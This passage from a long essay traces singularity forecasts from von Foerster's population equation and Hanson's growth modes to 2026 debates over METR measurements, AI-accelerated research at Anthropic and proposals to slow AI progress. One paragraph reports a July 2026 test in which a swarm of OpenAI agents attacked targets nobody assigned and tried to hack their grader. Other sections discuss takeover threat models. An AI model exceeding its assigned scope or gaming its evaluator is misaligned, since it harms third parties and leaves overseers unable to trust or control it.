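In this loop, more people produced more inventions, and more inventions allowed the Earth to support more people. The first link may well have held, but the second did not, because people in rich countries, and then in most others, used their new wealth to live better and had fewer children. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility "that people might choose to have fewer children".

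Von Foerster's 1960 paper called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. No world authority ran a peoplo-stat, and the population is still growing, but the forecast was conditional, and its condition failed in much the way von Foerster and his co-authors wanted. The equation had no term for choice, since it made growth depend on population size alone.

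When the date arrived, much of the commentary was about how serious the prediction had been. Cohen said that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the precise date was a joke. The figure 2026.87 does correspond to 13 November, but the paper's margin of error is five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and never revealed the joke. Von Foerster once wrote a withering rebuttal to a critical letter, learned at the last moment that the letter was also a joke, and had to revise his reply in a hurry. MacEachern reads the article as an exercise in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and as a warning that a species able to overcome famine and disease would have to limit itself deliberately.

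Some reports on the anniversary, including UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), described the predicted growth as exponential. Exponential growth would not have implied a specific date, because it does not become infinite in finite time.

### From people to output

*1960*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of a singularity. On his account, technological growth had depended on a growing supply of people to invent things. Machinery made up for some of the loss after the Industrial Revolution, but it could not turn wealth into researchers. AI might restore the feedback loop by letting companies spend their profits on more AI systems to do research, without waiting for the population to grow.

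If that is the mechanism, economic output is a better measure than population. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the second about 600, ending around 1570. The next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975. Up to that point the pattern resembles a hyperbola, but the next doubling took 20 years and the one after it more than 20.

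Output over such long periods is hard to measure. Christiano's figures come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had no national accounts for early periods and estimated output largely from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. A chart of world output before the last few centuries therefore mostly shows population. If the population estimate for AD 1 were wrong by a factor of two, the thousand-year doubling could actually have been no growth at all, or a quadrupling.

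Recent figures have a different weakness, which is that it is unclear how to value new goods in terms of earlier output. A medieval king could not have bought an antibiotic at any price, for example. DeLong published one series that adjusts for the greater variety of goods people can now buy and another that does not. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, uses the second. The choice of series affects how much growth appears to have accelerated. Output is easier to measure than superhuman intelligence, but a singularity defined by output would still depend partly on accounting rules.

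### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, who had found Vinge's concept of the singularity hard to pin down, thought people were fitting the wrong kind of curve to this history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998; revised 2000) describes the past as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by jumps. Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced its oldest figures with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

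He first tried a hyperbola. The best fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent. A sum of four exponentials cut the error to 1.8 per cent. His preferred model combined three exponentials, with an extra parameter for each transition that sets how sudden it is, and had an error of 1.7 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the exponential models, which each have eight adjustable parameters, while the hyperbola has three.

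In 2008 he set out the argument for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with these rounded figures:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 (by 2008) |

Hanson called each switch a singularity, meaning "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". By this definition, a singularity is a lasting jump in the growth rate, and Hanson accepts the odd consequence that two have already happened. Famous inventions such as writing and the computer hardly changed the growth rate by comparison. He noted that no single technology visibly accelerated world output between 1950 and 2003, although computing power was growing rapidly along the curves that impressed Kurzweil.

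If growth sped up by another factor of 60 to 250 from a doubling time of 15 years, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, the figure his preferred model gave for industry once it had fully taken over. In the May 2000 version of the paper he expected a doubling time measured in weeks, and by December he was writing of days. He also imagined a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved. In that case, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and could grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

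The forecast of the date is much weaker. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, his preferred model puts the next jump in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which he counts as an earlier mode, the date is about 2072. Two or three past cases are too few for a much better forecast. The evidence for the hunting era is also thin, since its steady growth is inferred from about three population figures, from two million years ago, about 750,000 years ago and just before farming began.

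Hanson tested the method on the past by fitting his sum of four exponentials only to data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output grew 37-fold. This is impressive, though he had chosen the form of the model knowing how the twentieth century had gone. The three-mode model that he preferred did worse, predicting 22-fold growth. Its published parameters also imply that the doubling time should have fallen from about 14 years in 2000 to about 12 by 2026, as industry finished replacing the older mode, but Christiano's list shows the doubling time getting longer.

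In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson restated the prediction in a testable form. Within a century or so, the economy should go through a transition lasting less than five years, after which it doubles every month or faster.

### A jump without superintelligence

Hanson's account matters most to the dispute over definitions because his next singularity does not require a mind better than ours. He ruled out most possible causes as too small to speed up the whole economy. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital cheaper, and he put that at less than 10 per cent of US output. Human time and attention, by contrast, are always in short supply. Wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly.

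A machine that could do most jobs as well as a person would relieve that shortage. Hanson thought the most likely such machine was an emulation of a human brain. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth perhaps thousands.

Machines have been taking over human work for centuries without causing such a jump, so he needed to explain why emulations would cause one. He compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The tasks that machines do best are already under water, and the tasks that people still do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground. Usually the sea covers a little more land each year, and automating those tasks makes the remaining human work more valuable. Car factories ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of people who designed cars. An emulation would be about as good as a human at nearly everything, so a small fall in its cost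 could flood a wide plateau of jobs almost at once.

Growth would then speed up for three reasons. A factory can make a worker much faster than parents and schools can, which Hanson thought might double or quadruple growth by itself. The price of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so once workers are computers, the price of workers falls at that rate too. And a larger computer industry would improve computers faster. He concluded that very rapid growth does not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases.

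Hanson's future is a much more concrete version of the imaginary case that separates the two definitions. Output doubles every few weeks while every mind is at the human level, though many of them run fast. It would not be a singularity under the intelligence definition, but someone who lived through it would probably find that conclusion pedantic.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that more researchers and users keep bringing faster improvement, while chip-making has needed more and more researchers just to hold its pace. But a population of factory-built workers can grow as fast as factories can make them, and von Foerster's loop has lacked that kind of growth since the 1960s. Hanson's argument therefore holds even if ideas are quite hard to find, at least until energy, materials or land run short.

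### Nordhaus's tests and Roodman's model

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; published in a journal in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether anything in the economic data suggests that such an acceleration is coming. He defined the singularity by the rate of economic growth, as a boundary after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes that growth accelerate sharply.

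His model depends on how easily information technology can replace everything else, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is exactly 1, firms respond to a fall in the price of computers by buying just enough more of them to keep computers' share of spending constant. If it is below 1, that share falls as computers get cheaper, and the things computers cannot do come to dominate the economy and slow its growth. If it is above 1, the share rises, and the fast-improving sector makes up more and more of the economy.

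According to Hanson's summary in *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus's example has an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed amount of labour, and technical progress that makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year. The pace of invention is constant, yet economic growth accelerates because capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. The process is slow at first. On a rough calculation, capital's share takes most of a century to rise from a third to nine tenths.

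If the economy were on this path, productivity growth and wage growth should be accelerating. Capital should be getting cheaper at an increasing pace, there should be more of it relative to output, and it should take a rising share of income. Information technology should make up a rising share of the capital stock. Nordhaus compared these six predictions mainly with US data and found four of the quantities moving the wrong way. Only the two shares were rising, and at their recent pace both would take about a century or more to reach the levels the model requires. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, reports his conclusion that the singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

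The tests are good evidence against the claim that computers were already carrying the economy into an explosion, because productivity should not slow down for decades on the way to one. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden jump. In Hanson's landscape, the sea can rise for years with little effect on wages or the capital share before it covers the plateau, so data from before the flood would look ordinary. The tests also extrapolate trends from a period when machines could do few whole jobs. The Lucas critique applies here again, since an elasticity measured in that period may not hold for machines that can do most jobs.

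David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a very different date using data that covered a longer period. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. In its median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047.

Roodman's main innovation was his treatment of chance. The usual method draws a smooth curve through history and treats every departure from it as an error with no effect on what follows. According to a comment that appears to be his, in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, if the errors can be anything, then every curve fits, including the Manhattan skyline. In Roodman's model, a plague or a burst of invention changes the level of output, and because growth depends on that level, it also changes everything that follows. The model therefore produces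 a range of possible histories, and one can check whether the actual one would be unusual among them.

He did not forecast that anything would become infinite in 2047. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the model could produce collapse as well as explosion, and he concluded that the system is unstable over the long run. The comment also acknowledges that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than an informal debate.

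Nordhaus and Roodman disagree mostly about which part of the past to trust. Growth over the last fifty years has been steady or slowing, with no sign of a singularity, but over ten thousand years the same period looks like a pause in an acceleration. In Hanson's account of growth modes, steady growth is normal between jumps and is little help in predicting when the next one will come. Von Foerster's case is a warning against extending the hyperbola without checking its mechanism, but it does not show that the mechanism can never return. Output figures cannot settle whether AI can restore it, because that depends on what AI can do.

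### World output as a clock for AI

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano used economic output to define how suddenly AI would transform the world. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever sustained.

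The names are misleading, because even a "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. On the hyperbola, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year one and then a one-year one, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff goes from unprecedented growth to annual doubling within about six years. AISafety.info notes that he expects a slow takeoff and still considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". Even Hanson's gradual scenario, in which growth goes from normal to annual doubling in three years, would only just count as slow. If the growth rate rises by a steady percentage over those three years, output slightly more than doubles in the four years before the annual doublings begin.

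Christiano expected the slow version because he thought weaker AI would come before very powerful AI and would already be very valuable. Companies would compete to use it, so output would rise before any system was capable enough to change everything at once. The definition is useful because people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still bet on it, but it does not indicate whether any machine is more intelligent than a human.

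The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds" (2020) that what matters is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That could come years before output accelerates. A small group could use an AI that is very good at persuasion, hacking or military planning to gain power without adding much to world output. A developer might keep its best system for its own research instead of selling access. Even a system on sale would take time to affect output, since firms have to reorganise, build and get permission before they can use it fully.

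The Aztec capital fell to Hernán Cortés and his allies in 1521. By Christiano's figures, world output was then in the middle of a doubling that took about 600 years, which is growth of a little over 0.1 per cent a year. Even an Aztec with perfect statistics on world output would have seen nothing unusual in them.

Kokotajlo also thought that output was a poor guide to the features of takeoff that matter to people trying to prepare, such as whether small accidents give warning of large ones, how many rival projects there are and how widely people recognise the danger. For example, output could rise gradually while one project secretly pulled far ahead, or jump suddenly in a world that had years of warning. He also concluded that decades of disappointing growth are weak evidence that powerful AI is far away, as is the fact that AI has not yet visibly added to growth.

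Christiano's essay gives a partial answer by treating output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. An AI that can outwit governments should be good at many things people will pay for, and slightly less capable versions should have made a lot of money first. This is plausible if AI improves gradually and developers sell what they have, but less so if systems go from useful to dangerous in two years while the average firm takes ten to adopt them.

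A second answer is to watch the fast-growing part of the economy instead of the total. Suppose an AI-run sector makes up a ten-thousandth of world output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. For about seven years it adds less than one percentage point a year to world growth, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. After about fourteen years it is as large as everything else combined. Someone who follows the sector can see the doubling from the start. Hanson made the same point about growth modes, which exist on a small scale well before they affect the total. But most small sectors that double every year soon stop, so watching them gives more false alarms as well as earlier warnings. It also misses any system that nobody sells. Detecting such a system would require measuring AI's contribution to research inside the companies that build it.

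These answers defend output as a warning sign only in some scenarios. Output is easier to defend as a definition, because a singularity could consist of explosive growth even if the decisive events came earlier, just as the Industrial Revolution was real although no single year's output made it evident. Kokotajlo's harder case is the one in which output never accelerates. National accounts value goods at the prices people pay. If machines took control and built factories for their own purposes, production might double every month with no buyers and no prices, and it is unclear what a statistician should record. The change would still show up in energy use or the number of machines, but these are not measures of economic growth.

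## Rates and thresholds in the debate about present AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Large language models gave people who argue about the singularity something to measure besides world output. These AI systems, which learn from enormous amounts of text, became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers have released new models every few months since, so researchers can plot each model's test score against its release date. Some people in the debate look at the slope of these charts, while others ask only whether some future model will be more intelligent than we are.

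Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He said that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

Altman's explanation is that technological progress is one smooth exponential, which looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", a line quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. Kelly made much the same observation about exponentials in 2006, but used it to argue that the singularity is always near and never here, whereas Altman argues that it is here and will be gentle.

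A smooth curve does not guarantee a gentle outcome. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machines improve by the same amount every year and still pass humans on a particular date. The event horizon is also an odd metaphor for reassurance, since an astronaut who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special at the horizon but can never get out. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Altman cares about the level of capability as well as how fast it grows, and his essay calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, as Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* notes.

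In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by only a few per cent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows far faster, because developers keep buying more chips and getting more out of each one. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, they argue, total research effort will grow at this faster rate.

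This argument depends almost entirely on pace. If a century of progress happens in a decade, progress is ten times as fast as usual, but legislatures and courts still work at their normal speed. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict them. If everything except the governments had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about sixteen months to do what took them thirteen years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has the same worry. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

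The forecast requires only a very large number of artificial researchers, not a mind above the human level. Like Hanson's economy of emulations, it could come true in full without producing a singularity under the intelligence definition.

### The length of task that a model completes

The most widely cited evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time each task takes a person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to half. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

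In 2023 the best models could do tasks that take people a few minutes, such as fixing a simple bug. According to foxphilip's explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, later models can do tasks that take people eight hours or more, such as building a complete software library.

How much progress METR's tests show depends on the success rate required. When METR first tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it put the 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes but the 80 per cent horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure was a record, but the second was about the same as for older models. The improvement on METR's tasks therefore mattered mainly to users who could check the results and discard half of them, and hardly at all to those who needed reliable work.

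METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a faster trend for recent models, with a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at 89 days, which would be about seventeenfold growth a year. The two recent doubling times differ by only two and a half weeks, but after three years of compounding the second gives a horizon four times as long.

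Growth that doubles every 89 days is extremely fast, but it is still exponential if the doubling time stays constant. The drop from seven months to three looks more like a lasting jump in the growth rate than a continuing rise, a distinction that Trammell and Korinek draw. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI, including the METR horizon, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. If they caused the acceleration, people sped up AI progress with a new method, without needing feedback from machines. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

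METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model fails, and METR has few that take a person longer than two working days. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.5, for which the upper end of the estimate was over 20 hours, probably because of noise in a small sample. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

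A model's time horizon could become infinite even though its abilities remained finite. If the model usually succeeded at every task that people can do, however long the task took them, there would be no task length at which its success rate fell to half. So if machines ever reach that level, the curve must at some point bend upwards from an exponential, even if the machines are improving steadily by every other measure. A vertical line on this chart would show that machines had crossed a threshold, not that they were improving infinitely fast.

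### Arguments that start from a threshold

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not rely on any of these trends. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a condition but no date. They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what goals such a system will end up with. In their view, a superintelligence with goals even slightly foreign to ours would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and people would not survive to try again.

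Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would still hold if AI progress slowed to a tenth of its present rate tomorrow, provided that nobody used the extra time to learn how to control what AI systems want. Pace affects that condition, because slower progress would let researchers study many generations of machines that were somewhat too weak to be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to explain why the lessons would not carry over. They answer that a machine able to kill everyone is in a different situation from one that is not, so the final step is always new, however slowly AI reaches that level of capability.

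In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement contains no forecast and sets no limit on the rate of progress, so companies could comply while improving narrower systems as fast as they liked.

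The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both camps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from adoption, when people and firms change how they work. Invention can be very fast while adoption takes decades. Factories got little benefit from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines around them. On this view, rapidly rising test scores are weak evidence of how fast life will change.

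Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful concept. They argue that the property that matters for safety is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people can limit a system's power without first settling how intelligent it is. Yudkowsky and Soares think power can't be separated from intelligence, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to gain power that its makers had not thought of.

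During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident shows that a leading developer failed to keep limits on its agents' power in place, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such limits. It does not show that such limits are bound to fail, since the agents were far from superintelligent.

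### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are shortest when the inventor and the adopter are the same company. An AI developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has seen it. Kokotajlo made a similar point when he argued that world output is a poor warning sign.

Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* reproduces a passage from January 2026 in which Amodei still saw "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. But he also wrote that a feedback loop was gaining momentum, and that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor. By September he thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation.

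That month Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. Despite this increase, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

The two findings are compatible. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, Naam stressed the difference between the level AI has reached and the rate at which it improves. The share of work that Claude leads is also a level. Suppose Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, measured by the time it would take people, and finishes that part instantly. The other 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so the work as a whole goes only about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup must come from Claude's help with the tasks that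 people lead.

Two months later METR published the first detailed outside examination of the question, after eleven weeks inside the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews, and covers models that Anthropic had not released. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

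The calculation behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress each year. This result depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in one recent document and about 1.7 times in another. Its statement in September that it saw no sustained doubling therefore conflicts less with METR's figure than it first appears to.

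METR was confident that Anthropic's spending on training compute had not accelerated enough to explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration. On a simple reading, progress is now twice as fast as before, and would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR also thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

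According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model. Anthropic staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not mean an equally faster company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the company as a whole would work about twice as fast, so even the employees' highest figure could be true.

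The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate improvement. Growth in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

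Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He defended the redactions by saying that an account of what drives the speedup would be "a road map for others to go faster", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

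METR's estimate is still the best evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. Before it appeared, some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Whether the loop would keep accelerating

One year of data can show that a line has become steeper, but hardly whether it will keep getting steeper, so a doubling does not establish an explosion. METR saw no sign that ideas, chips or data would run out within the next twelve months, and considered further acceleration a significant risk. It admitted that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

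According to Forethought, if AI does all the research, progress accelerates when doubling research effort more than doubles output, because more than twice as much effort then goes into the next doubling. For AI software, its central estimate is that each doubling of thinking effort produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

These numbers convert into the feedback exponent φ used throughout. If effort is proportional to software quality, and each doubling of total effort to date brings r doublings of quality, then φ = 2 − 1/r. The central estimate gives a φ of about 1.17, slightly above the threshold of 1 for infinite growth in finite time. The low end gives −0.5, at which progress quickly slows down, and the high end gives 1.7. Forethought puts the chance that software alone would keep accelerating at about 50 per cent, which is fair given how far the range extends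 on both sides of 1.

Forethought raises its odds of an explosion to about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 per cent if robots build the chip factories too. It expects the software, chip-design and chip-production loops to start in that order, each slower than the last. Training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. The explosion Forethought considers most likely is therefore also the least sudden. These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

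None of the loops could run forever. Forethought estimates that better software could multiply the effective computing power available to AI by about 10^13 before reaching physical limits. If recent patterns hold, that would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips might add two more jumps, and producing more chips another two to five. These estimates are very rough, but they shift the question from how fast AI could improve to how far. It is unknown whether four such jumps would be enough for superintelligence.

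Forethought declines to say how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion, calling any such figure "fairly arbitrary". It allows for an explosion without acceleration, in which AI replaces human researchers and progress jumps to a much higher rate and stays there.

### Governing the pace

Because of this acceleration, Amodei called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which it improves its models, so that safety work could keep up. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 proposal that also focuses on governing pace. He asked companies to give permanent outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same.

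Anthropic already had a policy that ties stricter safeguards to specified levels of capability and risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* points out that Amodei now also wanted the overall pace managed. One of Anthropic's thresholds is defined by a rate, which the company calls "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the November report, progress had already crossed that threshold.

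Yet Amodei's reasons for slowing down depend as much on how capable models are as on how fast they improve. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the first prominent calls for one appeared, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, a slowdown is worthwhile only once models are capable enough for researchers to study these dangers, and before they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

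A call for slower progress is also ambiguous without a baseline. METR made its assessment in the same months that Amodei called for restraint. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic could have halved its rate of progress in October 2026 and still improved its models as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025.

Amodei (2026) made more definite proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new leading model, during which it could not use the model to make future models more capable. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that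 he would allow narrow exceptions for safety work, and that the fifth element would let authorities stop companies from training or using extremely capable models that fail safety standards. The fifth element therefore sets a threshold, based on safety rather than on intelligence alone.

Anthropic set itself a shorter wait of 14 days. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

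A waiting period acts directly on the feedback loop, as a simple version of Chalmers's speed explosion shows. Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to develop, and each new generation doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If nobody may use a new model for research until two months after its completion, and older models carry on in the meantime, only two generations are complete after a year. As with a fixed delay in making chips, growth can no longer become infinite on any date, but it still accelerates, and nine generations are complete by month 17.

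The rule therefore removes the mathematical singularity and delays the rest by several months. This supports a complaint by Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he said that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Real research would speed up less smoothly than in the example, because training runs and experiments take time. But where these delays are already long, an additional wait matters less.

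### Prohibiting a capability

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, so the bill combines a capability threshold with a delay. Representative Ro Khanna instead wanted to ban AI from improving itself. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he objects that Amodei's first essay left out this step, which he considers the most obvious one.

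If superintelligence would be fatal whenever it arrived, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, then a speed limit that delays it by two years helps only if people do something decisive in that time. Someone who worries mainly about a century of change in a decade would find a ban on superintelligence inadequate, because large numbers of human-level AI researchers could bring about that change without breaking the ban.

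A ban on a capability is also hard to enforce, because nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not yet exist. Inspectors would have to measure something they can count instead. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that controls advanced chips, and suggest that monitoring might have to start with anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would require. Methods also improve, so any fixed limit on chips would permit more capable models every year unless the treaty also restricted research.

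Regulating the pace of AI development runs into the same difficulty when it depends on tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that approving models case by case would fail because scientists cannot reliably determine what a future model might do. Companies might then continue dangerous work with official approval. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty, since an inspector with access to a company's records can check a date more easily than a model's intelligence.

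Both kinds of policy need rivals to cooperate. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of such rivalry. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

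In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, he disagrees with advocates of a ban mainly about what governments can be made to agree on. If he would not, they disagree about whether people can safely build a mind that surpasses them, which a slower schedule does not settle.
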